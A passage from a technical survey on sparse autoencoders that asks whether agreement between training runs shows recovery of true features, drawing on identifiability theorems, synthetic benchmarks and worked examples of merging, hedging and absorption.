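The argument holds only when the SAE has as many latents as there are true features. If it has more, the surplus latents have no true feature to link them to latents in the other run. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 true features. The GT-MCC, which counts only the best 80 matches, was 0.95, although the PW-MCC over all 160 latents was only 0.77. Had the number of latents equaled the number of true features, a PW-MCC of 0.77 would have meant that at least one run's GT-MCC was below about 0.94. An SAE can also be too small. If there are 800 true features and only 80 latents, two runs can learn different true features.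 Every latent is then correct, and the disagreement shows only that each dictionary is incomplete.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) write in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that if agreement between runs is poor, recovery of any ground truth is necessarily poor too. That holds for dictionaries of the right size, but the SAEs with 160 latents are a counterexample to the general claim.

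Agreement between runs doesn't limit how far their features can be from the true ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Unless two of these variations are equal, the directions are unique up to sign, so PCA finds the same ones on every run. For example, suppose a plane has two true features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each activation contains exactly one of them, in a random positive or negative amount. If the two are equally common and equally strong, PCA returns (0.89, 0.45), which lies midway between them, and (0.45, −0.89), which is perpendicular to that. Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) is 1, but similarity to the true features (GT-MCC) is 0.67. Under superposition there are more true features than dimensions, so PCA can't recover them all, because it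 returns at most one direction per dimension.

### What a new seed can and cannot reveal

Runs that differ only in their seed can disagree only if training can reach more than one solution. Either the loss has several equally good solutions, or the optimiser stops at different local optima. All runs share the same loss, architecture and training data, so the errors these cause can repeat in every run.

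*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can learn the true feature directions and still assign the wrong activation values. The paper studies a simplified SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, and assumes that overlapping features point away from each other in a regular pattern. Under these assumptions, a dictionary of the true directions minimises the loss. In one example, two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. They partly cancel in the activation vector, and the SAE assigns them 0.2 and 0. Every seed that leads to this solution gives the same wrong values. The problem disappears in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no activation contains more than one feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true directions are the unique optimum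 for an SAE of the right size.

Statisticians usually vary the data instead, and they have to choose the size of the change carefully. As von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, points out, too large a change can destroy the structure that the method should find, and too small a change makes the results trivially stable. A new starting point is too small a change for the Lasso. For an SAE it is often large enough to alter the result, but it tests for different errors than new data would:

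| Source of error | New seed, same data | New data, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Training can end in several solutions | Visible | Visible only if the new data change where training ends |
| An accident of the particular sample | Hidden | Visible |
| A misleading pattern present in all such data | Hidden | Hidden |
| A flaw in the loss or the architecture | Hidden | Hidden |

The correlated variable that misled the Lasso in the previous section belongs in the third row.

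### Stability and a unique optimum

Even perfect stability under new data may show only that the loss has a single optimum. The clearest proof comes from clustering, the task of dividing data points into groups. Analysts often choose the number of groups that gives the most stable result. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) examined what this kind of stability measures when samples are very large.

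They consider algorithms that minimise a loss, such as *k*-means, which minimises the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. They measure instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples, as the sample size goes to infinity. One such distance is the probability that two random points are together in one clustering and apart in the other. They prove that if the loss has a unique minimiser $C^*$ on the full distribution, the instability is zero. With enough data, each run ends close to $C^*$, so by the triangle inequality any two runs are close to each other. The proof does not require $C^*$ to be the right clustering.

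Ben-David and colleagues give simple examples. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no groups, but *k*-means cuts the interval into equal pieces and is stable for any number of them. Points spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, form two groups. With three clusters, *k*-means can split either interval equally well, so the result is unstable. Moving a little probability from the left interval to the right breaks the tie. *k*-means then always splits the right interval, so the result is stable even though three is still the wrong number of groups.

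They also prove a partial converse, that symmetries like the one between the two equal intervals make the result unstable. They conjecture that the result is unstable whenever there are several distinct optima.

The theorem covers algorithms that find the best solution. In practice, *k*-means often stops at a local optimum that depends on its starting centres. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, analyse when different starting centres lead to the same optimum. Changing the starting centres is the closest counterpart to changing an SAE's seed, so SAEs can disagree even if their loss has a single best solution. If they agree because they all reach a unique optimum, we still need a reason to think that optimum is the true dictionary.

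### When only one dictionary fits the data

Such reasons exist for data that are sparse enough. Suppose that every activation is exactly $x=D^*z$, where $D^*$ has $n$ directions and $z$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that it has at most $k$ non-zero entries. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many vectors $z$ give the same $x$, but it may be that only one of them is $k$-sparse. The spark condition requires this:

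$$D^*z=D^*z'\ \text{ for } k\text{-sparse } z,z'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad z=z' .$$

Equivalently, every set of $2k$ directions in $D^*$ must be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others. This is impossible if $2k$ exceeds the number of dimensions. Otherwise, randomly chosen directions satisfy it with probability one.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that enough data of this kind determine the dictionary. They construct a set of

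$$N=k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

There is a set of $k$-sparse vectors that can be used to identify every $D^*$ satisfying the spark condition. If another dictionary with $n$ directions exactly reproduces all the activations that $D^*$ produces from these vectors, also using $k$-sparse vectors, then it contains the same directions as $D^*$, up to order and scale. This result doesn't assume that the other dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

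When $k=1$, each activation is a multiple of one true direction, so the data lie on $n$ lines through the origin. A dictionary that has $n$ directions and uses one at a time must put one along each line. In the PCA example, a method that learns such a dictionary would find both true features.

For larger $k$, the activations that contain the same $k$ features span a $k$-dimensional subspace. The construction includes $k\binom{n}{k}$ activations for each combination of features, but the other dictionary has only $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations. At least $k$ of these activations must therefore use the same combination in the other dictionary, and that combination's directions must span the same subspace. If two combinations share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet only along that feature's line, so the arrangement of the subspaces determines the individual directions.

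Fewer activations are enough when each one contains a random combination of features in random amounts. In that case, $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{n}{k}$ activations are sufficient with probability at least $1-\beta$. For 16 features with 3 active at a time, that is 44,800 activations for a probability of 95 per cent, against 940,800 in the general construction. At the scale of language models, both methods require far too many activations to be practical. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on 512 million tokens, but there are about $3\times10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096. The theorems give sufficient numbers, which Hillar and Sommer note could be reduced, but the theorems offer no guarantee for a dataset of that size.

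### Applying the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues use this theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can agree across seeds. A TopK SAE uses at most $k$ latents by construction. Their argument also requires the SAE to reconstruct its training data almost exactly, and the data to include the set of activations from the theorem. The SAE must also have the round-trip property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse vector and encoding the result returns the same vector. This property implies the spark condition because if two different $k$-sparse vectors decoded to the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them, and the round trip would fail for the other.

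Any two TopK SAEs that meet these conditions on the same data must have the same dictionary up to order and scale. To conclude that it is the true dictionary, we also have to assume that the data came from a dictionary of the same size with $k$-sparse amounts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that recovery requires such extra assumptions. For a language model, the full list looks like this:

| Assumption | Can researchers check it on a language model? |
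|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed true directions | No |
| At most $k$ true features are active at once | No |
| There are as many latents as true features | No |
| The SAE uses at most $k$ latents | Yes, true by construction for TopK |
| The SAE reconstructs the data exactly | Yes, and in practice it does not |
| The dictionary satisfies the spark condition | Only approximately, and only for the learned dictionary |
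| The data contain enough combinations of features | No |

The GPT-2 SAE described earlier, for example, has an explained variance of 0.892, so its reconstructions miss about a tenth of the variation. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not a formal guarantee.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the unchecked assumptions hold. Under the theorem's assumptions, every run recovers the same dictionary, so the runs agree. Disagreement therefore means at least one assumption failed, but runs can also agree for other reasons, as they do with PCA.

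### Identifiability with imperfect reconstruction

Nelson and colleagues replace exact agreement with approximate agreement, and define identifiability without mentioning true features. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data,

$$\lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon_z\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\epsilon_D$$

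for almost every activation $x$, where $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small errors and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs.

The definition covers activation values as well as directions because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. Suppose four latents have different directions in the same plane. Any point in the plane is a combination of two of them, and also of the other two. Two SAEs can then have the same dictionary and reconstructions but activate different latents.

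To rule this out, they use a condition that researchers can measure. Take the latents that are active on either of two random inputs. For every vector $z$ that is non-zero only on those latents, the approximate restricted isometry property requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

For small $\delta$, this means the directions are nearly perpendicular. Unlike the spark condition, which covers every possible set of $2k$ latents, this condition covers only the combinations that occur, so samples are enough to estimate how well it holds.

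Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs are nearly identical if both satisfy this property, both reconstruct almost every activation with small error, and their latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original assumption about varied amounts was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

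They say that the theorem does not show recovery of a true dictionary. In principle, the true dictionary could replace one of the two SAEs in the theorem if it were the same size and its activation values met the same conditions. But researchers can check those conditions only for SAEs they have trained.

### A training method that provably recovers true features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery directly, without assuming that the number of true features is known. Each activation may contain only a small, fixed number of features, none in a negligible amount. The features' directions must be nearly perpendicular, and any two features must rarely occur together. Any other dictionary that explains the data and also meets these conditions then either has nearly the same directions or splits some true features into several parts, which combine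 to approximate the original directions.

The limit on co-occurrence is strict. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any other given feature must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.8 per cent for 16,384 true features. Real text probably violates this, since a feature for a French word would nearly always occur with a feature for French. Researchers can't measure how often true features co-occur in a language model, but in simulations by Chen and colleagues, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold.

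They also prove that a particular training algorithm finds the features. The algorithm gives every latent a fixed negative bias, which controls how often the latent is active. The theorem assumes that the true directions are random, every feature is common and strong enough, the bias is in a suitable range and the SAE is wide enough. Under these assumptions, with high probability, each true feature has at least one latent almost perfectly aligned with it after a fixed number of training steps. The guarantee covers a simplified algorithm in which latents learn independently, not the TopK or L1 training that researchers commonly use.

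With independent learning, the condition requires roughly a million latents per true feature if each activation contains three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1 per cent of inputs. The corresponding simulations used at most three per feature, because in ordinary training a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, so the others learn something else. The theorem guarantees one good latent per true feature but does not constrain the rest. Two runs could therefore both recover every true feature and still have a low PW-MCC, because most of their latents would be surplus.

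## Synthetic data: stability and recovery measured together

Researchers can't check most of these assumptions on a language model, but they can choose a dictionary themselves and generate activations from it. They can then train several SAEs on this synthetic data with different seeds, comparing the SAEs with each other to measure agreement and with the dictionary to measure recovery.

### How researchers generate the data

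Researchers usually generate synthetic activations with the formula $x=D^*z^*$, without noise. They draw a random direction for each true feature, and these directions form the columns of $D^*$. For each activation $x$, they choose which features are active and in what amounts, which gives $z^*$. They then add up the directions in those amounts and give the SAE only the sum.

The simplest experiment by Song and colleagues has 16 true features in a space of 8 dimensions. Each of its 50,000 activations contains three randomly chosen features in normally distributed amounts. One activation might be 0.5 times feature 2, plus 0.9 times feature 11, minus 1.2 times feature 7.

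Some features in a real network are presumably much more common than others, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Both have 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the first, each feature is active in 0.625 per cent of activations. In the second, the frequencies range from about 6 per cent down to about 3 in a million.

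Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also make features depend on one another in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. For each activation, they draw correlated random numbers, one per feature, and a feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold. They also arrange 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a feature for Paris might require a feature for cities. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

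### Three ways to score recovery

GT-MCC is the average cosine similarity between matched latents and true features. A dictionary $A$ of $n$ latents $a_i$ may differ in size from the true dictionary of $N$ features $d^*_j$, so Song and colleagues match $\min(n, N)$ pairs and average over those.

The feature recovery rate is the share of true features that have at least one latent close to them. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, write it as

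$$\text{FRR}_t(A)=\frac1N\,\#\Big\{j:\max_i|\cos(a_i,d^*_j)|\ge t\Big\},$$

where $t$ is a chosen cut-off. This is a form of recall. It ignores latents that match nothing, so adding latents can raise it but never lower it.

Neither score accounts for when a latent is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it. Suppose a feature is active in 100 activations, its latent is active in 120, and both are active in 90. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

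F1 has the same formula as the F-measure from variable selection, but it counts activations instead of features. If an SAE had a single latent that was active exactly when its feature was, its average F1 would be 1, but its F-measure would be about 0.0001 because it would have recovered only one of the 16,384 features.

### Dictionaries of the right size

In their simplest experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16 latents, as many as there are true features. TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, while standard SAEs, which use the L1 penalty, reached 0.63. PW-MCC, the agreement between seeds, ended close to GT-MCC for both types. The two scores also moved together during training. For the standard SAE, both rose to about 0.72 and then fell.

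This is the best evidence that agreement can serve as a proxy for recovery, but the setting was designed to fit the theory for TopK. The SAEs have the right number of latents and the true value of $k$ (the next section covers a wrongly chosen $k$).

The standard SAE's low score is also hard to interpret because the space has only 8 dimensions. A random direction in such a space has an average cosine of about 0.68 with the closest of 16 random features. One-to-one matching lowers this average somewhat, so a GT-MCC of 0.63 is close to what an untrained dictionary would get. Chance matters much less in larger spaces. In SynthSAEBench, for example, a true feature's cosine with its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15.

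Nelson and colleagues ran a larger version with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, 40 active at a time, and SAEs with 4,096 latents. TopK SAEs did much worse in this version, with an agreement between seeds of only 0.606. One cause is that the amount of a feature can be negative, while an ordinary TopK latent can only be positive. Two latents pointing in opposite directions are needed to represent one such feature, so 4,096 latents are too few. Allowing negative latent values raised the agreement to 0.935, and adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions raised it to 0.999.

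The experiment's main results include agreement but not recovery. By the inequality from the previous section, an agreement of 0.606 means that at least one SAE in a pair has a GT-MCC of 0.90 or less. An agreement of 0.999 sets no useful upper or lower limit on GT-MCC, although the near-perfect reconstructions of those SAEs make good recovery plausible.

The experiment also shows that SAEs that learn similar directions can still differ in which latents they activate. For the SAEs with an agreement of 0.935, Nelson and colleagues compared which latents two runs activated on the same input. Only 49 per cent of the latents that were active in either run were active in both. They then kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. The overlap rose to 91 per cent, so most of the difference in activations came from the encoders.

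### Too many or too few latents

Nobody knows the right number of latents for a language model. Song and colleagues tested SAEs with too many latents (twice the number of true features) and too few (a tenth of that number). The table adds the highest F- and G-measures that a dictionary of each size could reach.

| Dictionary | Latents | True features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC | Highest possible F | Highest possible G |
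|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar | 1 | 1 |
| Too large | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Too small | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

To get the last two columns, treat the latents as a selection of features. If $m$ latents each match a different true feature, precision is $m/n$ and recall is $m/N$, so

$$F=\frac{2m}{n+N},\qquad G=\frac{m}{\sqrt{nN}} .$$

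The number of matches cannot exceed the size of the smaller dictionary. If all 80 latents of the small SAE matched perfectly, precision would be 1 but recall only 0.1, which gives F = 160/880 = 0.18 and G = 0.32. GT-MCC would be 1, because it averages over the 80 latents and not the 720 unmatched features. This is the parsimony problem from variable selection. The SAE leaves out nine tenths of the features, but this lowers neither GT-MCC nor PW-MCC.

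The actual F-measure must be lower because the matches are imperfect. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, an average of 0.75 is possible with anywhere from 14 to all 80 latents matching, so F is between 0.03 and 0.18.

When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, GT-MCC averages over the true features and ignores the surplus latents, so it resembles recall. It resembles precision when the SAE has too few latents. With 160 latents and 80 features, at least 80 latents are duplicates or match nothing. If these count as false, precision is at most 0.5 and F at most 0.67. If duplicates count as correct, F can reach 1. It makes sense to count duplicates as false if we want a list of distinct features, and as correct if we only want to know whether each latent matches a true feature.

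Song and colleagues found that many of the surplus latents were close to true features. They attribute the lower agreement to these duplicates, because several latents match the same feature about equally well. But duplicates alone would not lower PW-MCC. If both runs had two perfect copies of every true feature, one-to-one matching would pair every latent with an identical one. Agreement falls when the runs duplicate different features, or when their surplus latents point in other directions.

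### When agreement rises and recovery doesn't

In another experiment, Song and colleagues kept 800 true features and 80 latents but divided the features into clusters of equal size. Each activation drew its eight active features from a single cluster.

| Clusters | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

Agreement, measured by PW-MCC, rose steadily with the number of clusters, while recovery did not change. The rise was small, but someone who saw only PW-MCC would have concluded that the SAEs were getting better.

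Recovery in this experiment was also poor. The activations have 20 dimensions, and 80 random directions in that space would have a GT-MCC of about 0.67 with 800 random features. Training raised the score by only about 0.07. Two random dictionaries of 80 directions would have a PW-MCC of at most about 0.56, so much of the agreement between seeds is also due to chance.

The setting with 100 clusters had the highest agreement of the four, and its GT-MCC was no lower than in the others. This is especially odd because each cluster in that setting has only eight features, so an activation that draws eight different features contains the whole cluster. If the amounts are independent and normally distributed, as in the simplest experiment, other sets of eight directions produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so no method could identify the true set.

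Agreement and recovery moved together more closely when some clusters were more common than others. Song and colleagues found that the number of latents devoted to a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.34. Suppose there are ten clusters of 80 features each, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, up to 1/10. The most common cluster would then get about 36 of the 80 latents, and the rarest cluster would get one or two. The SAEs also recovered common clusters better. In a larger version with 400,000 true features and 1,000 latents, the more frequently active latents matched more closely across seeds.

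Frequency can therefore make agreement and recovery rise together, because common features provide more training data. But the link between them weakened when frequencies differed most. There, only the most common clusters were recovered well, while agreement hardly depended on how often a latent was active. Other properties of features can also affect stability. In a toy model by Gerasimov and colleagues, true features confined to a shared low-dimensional space were much less stable than the others.

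### Is agreement a lower bound on recovery?

Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a proxy for recovery and a "practical lower bound" on it. PW-MCC is the lower score in every result in the two tables above that lists both. This would be useful if it held in general, because a PW-MCC of 0.8 on a language model would mean that recovery was at least 0.8.

A simple case shows when it holds. Suppose that two runs each have a latent with cosine $c$ to the same true feature $d^*$. Each latent is then a mixture of the feature and an error at right angles to it:

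$$a=c\,d^*+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;e,\qquad b=c\,d^*+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;e' ,$$

where $e$ and $e'$ have length one. If $s$ is the cosine between the two errors, the cosine between the latents is

$$\cos(a,b)=c^2+(1-c^2)\,s .$$

If the errors are unrelated, $s$ is close to zero and the agreement is $c^2$, which is lower than the recovery $c$. When recovery is 0.97, the agreement is 0.94, so the two scores are nearly equal, as they were for TopK in the simplest experiment. When recovery is 0.75, the agreement is 0.56.

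Agreement exceeds recovery once $s$, the cosine between the two runs' errors, exceeds $c/(1+c)$. For a recovery of 0.75, that threshold is about 0.43. If both runs make exactly the same error, agreement is 1 whatever the recovery. PW-MCC is therefore a lower bound on recovery only if the runs' errors are sufficiently different, and checking that requires the true features. The PCA example in the previous section violates the bound, with an agreement of 1 and a recovery of 0.67.

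### Tests on larger dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues gave SAEs the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number active (20). They counted a true feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

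Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage is surprising in one respect, because the number of active features varies between activations in their data, and BatchTopK matches this by letting the number of active latents vary, while TopK does not.

When the frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and almost all of those were among the most common. The SAEs have as many latents as there are features, so if each recovered feature has its own latent, the share recovered equals the F-measure. F is then 0.43 for TopK and below 0.1 for the rest.

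High explained variance is possible with so few features because feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity. A dictionary can miss thousands of rare features with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Latents that match no true feature can also contribute to explained variance, since an SAE can approximate an activation with directions that did not generate it.

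This experiment measured recovery but not agreement, so it doesn't show whether the failing designs learn the same wrong directions under every seed. Designs that did would be like method C from the section on variable selection, which always selects the same false variables.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs too few latents, 4,096 for 16,384 features, because they expect SAEs on language models to be too small as well. At this size, even perfect recovery would give an F-measure of only 0.4 and a G-measure of 0.5. The average F1 for detecting individual features could still reach 1, but the best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained on labels showing when each feature was active reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information that the SAEs do not extract.

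The number of active latents (L0) changes the kind of error an SAE makes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45. At higher values, latents detected more of their features' occurrences but were also active more often when the features were absent, so recall rose and precision fell. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark's documentation, gives the true number of active features as about 34, or about 25 counting only the 4,096 most common. Researchers don't know this number for a language model, so they can't use it to choose L0.

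Better reconstruction did not mean better recovery here either. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and GT-MCC but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each from what remains, reconstructed best but had poor F1 and GT-MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features less well.

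Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs with different seeds for each setting, and for most designs the scores varied too little to see in their graphs. Stable scores are different from agreement between latents, since two runs can have the same F1 whether they make the same errors or an equal number of different ones.

### Accurate detectors with inaccurate directions

Later work on the same benchmark showed the gap between detection and direction even more clearly. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude search for better designs, mostly on its own. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, which is about as good as the classifiers, but raised GT-MCC only from 0.78 to 0.84. The latents were active at almost exactly the right times but still pointed in noticeably wrong directions. Chanin suspects that some of the improvements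 are specific to this benchmark, and early tests on language models were inconclusive.

Most of the remaining error in direction comes from the size of the dictionary. Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true activation values, so that detection was perfect, and it reached a GT-MCC of only about 0.87. Regression analysis has a name for the cause: omitted-variable bias. If the decoder minimises the squared reconstruction error, the best direction for feature $i$ is

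$$\hat d_i=d^*_i+\sum_{j\ \text{omitted}}\beta_{ij}\,d^*_j ,$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how far the amount of the omitted feature $j$ rises with that of feature $i$ when the other included features are held fixed. If a feature for Paris has no latent of its own, the latent for cities tilts towards Paris, because this reduces the average error.

Unlike SAE training as a whole, this regression has a single best solution as long as no included feature is a linear combination of the others. So with enough data, every seed would lead to the same tilted directions. Agreement would be 1 and recovery 0.87, which again violates the proposed lower bound.

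### Stable averages, changing features

Tajfar and Tajfar looked at whether different runs recover the same features. They trained three SAEs with 1,024 latents on data made from 384 true features in 100 dimensions. Their training method was based on Chen and colleagues' method, described in the previous section. Each activation was the sum of three random features, rescaled to length one. The seed determined both the initial weights and the training data, so both differed between runs.

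The cut-off for recovery was a cosine of 0.927, strict enough that no latent can match two features. At the end of training, 55 per cent of the features were recovered in some runs but not in all three. The average best cosine per feature hardly varied between runs, at 0.902, 0.907 and 0.901.

The three runs recovered 96, 127 and 84 features. The reported differences between runs imply that the pairs shared 36, 23 and 35 recovered features, compared with averages of 32, 21 and 28 for random selections of the same sizes. The chance-corrected stability measure by Nogueira and colleagues, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 on average for random ones, is about 0.05, so which features passed the cut-off was almost random.

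Much of this instability comes from the choice of cut-off. The average best cosine is about 0.90, so many features lie close to the 0.927 cut-off and a small change moves them across it. At a cut-off of 0.8, each run recovered at least 97 per cent of the features. The runs missed 9, 7 and 10 features, so at most 26 of the 384, or 7 per cent, could have been recovered in some runs but not in others. Whether a claim that an SAE has recovered a particular feature is repeatable can therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, even with the same dictionaries.

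Longer training made recovery worse. Between the halfway point and the end, the share of features above the strict cut-off fell from 66–69 per cent to 22–33 per cent. Over the same period, the number of features on which two runs differed fell slightly, from 158–171 to 134–151, partly because the runs now agreed on many features that none of them recovered.

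## Agreement that comes from shared errors or added constraints

Runs can agree on a wrong dictionary because it has a lower training loss than the true one, so every run moves towards the same error. They can also agree because researchers gave them something in common, such as the same starting weights or a limit on the directions they can learn. Training with a new seed does little to help us detect either cause. So when a method raises agreement, we need to know whether it also improves recovery of the true features.

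### When the loss is lower for the wrong dictionary

Suppose two perpendicular true features, $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)$, are each either absent or present in an amount of 1. Half of the activations contain only A, 40 per cent contain both, and 10 per cent contain only B, so the average activation contains 1.4 features. The SAE is a TopK model without bias terms that has two latents but can use only one per input. With the true dictionary, it perfectly reconstructs activations that contain one feature. When both are present, it has to drop one, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4.

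Now tilt B's latent towards A by an angle $\varepsilon$. It fits the joint activations better and B alone slightly worse, and the average error becomes

$$0.4\,(1-\sin 2\varepsilon)+0.1\sin^2\varepsilon .$$

For small angles, the reduction in loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the increase to $\varepsilon^2$, so any small tilt lowers the loss overall. The loss is lowest at about 41 degrees, where B's latent is (0.66, 0.75) and the error is 0.047. No other pair of latents does better. All runs that find this pair agree perfectly (PW-MCC of 1), but their GT-MCC is only 0.87. If the SAE could use 1.4 latents on average, the true dictionary would reconstruct everything perfectly, and no other pair could do so without negative latent values.

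Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this merging in trained SAEs. In one experiment, five perpendicular features were each active 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They started another SAE at the true dictionary but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of it, which was negative when the correlation was negative.

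A larger experiment has 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 at the same L0, even though every one of the SAE's latents mixed features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct. A low L0 early in training also caused lasting errors. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the true features.

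The claim that different seeds would share this error is an inference from the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it whatever the starting weights. The proof does not show whether all seeds end at the same wrong dictionary, and in the two-feature example they might not. That example has a second local optimum, in which A's latent tilts towards B and B's latent is correct. Its error is higher, at 0.18, but so is its GT-MCC, at 0.94. Two runs that ended in different optima would have a PW-MCC of 0.81, and the disagreement would be a warning. If every run found the lower-error optimum, the warning would disappear and recovery would be worse.

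A check on a single SAE can sometimes detect errors that a comparison across seeds would miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents in one SAE, which rises when many latents contain parts of the same features. In the two-feature example, it is 0.66 for the best pair and 0 for the true pair. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the L0 they chose with this method was also the one at which single concepts were easiest to detect from a few latents. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If so, latents that mix features in this way may be common in the SAEs whose agreement researchers measure.

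An SAE can also have too few latents in total. If the SAE in the first example has only one latent, the direction with the lowest error is (0.85, 0.53), which is again a mixture. Chanin and others called this effect "feature hedging" in 2025. It resembles the omitted-variable bias of the previous section, where latents tilt towards features that have no latent of their own. Only one direction minimises the loss in the example, so runs that reach the minimum agree on it.

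For larger SAEs, this is again an inference. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 features, and agreement between runs was lower than feature recovery. But the features in each activation were chosen at random, so no correlations could push the runs towards the same mixtures.

### Absorption

A similar error can occur when one feature implies another. Let A now stand for "begins with L" and B for the word "lion". Suppose 60 per cent of activations contain only A, 10 per cent contain both, and 30 per cent contain neither. The true dictionary reconstructs "lion" by activating both latents at 1. A dictionary with the latents (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it perfectly, by activating only the second latent at 1.41.

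The second dictionary is sparser. It uses one latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty is 1.41 instead of 2. Since each direction has length one, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\ \ge\ \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert ,$$

with equality only if all the active latents point the same way. A latent that points straight at "lion" is therefore always the cheapest way to represent it. The latent for A then stays inactive on "lion", although the word begins with L. It has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 as a detector of A, and it misses the same word in every run. Chanin and others described this effect in 2024 and called it absorption.

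The best dictionaries for the three cases are:

| Case | Limit on the SAE | Best dictionary | Agreement | GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at low L0 | Two latents, one active | (1, 0) and (0.66, 0.75) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Hedging | One latent | (0.85, 0.53) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Absorption | Two latents, with an L1 penalty or one active | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.85 |

Every latent in the table has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a true feature, so all of them would count as correct at the usual cut-off.

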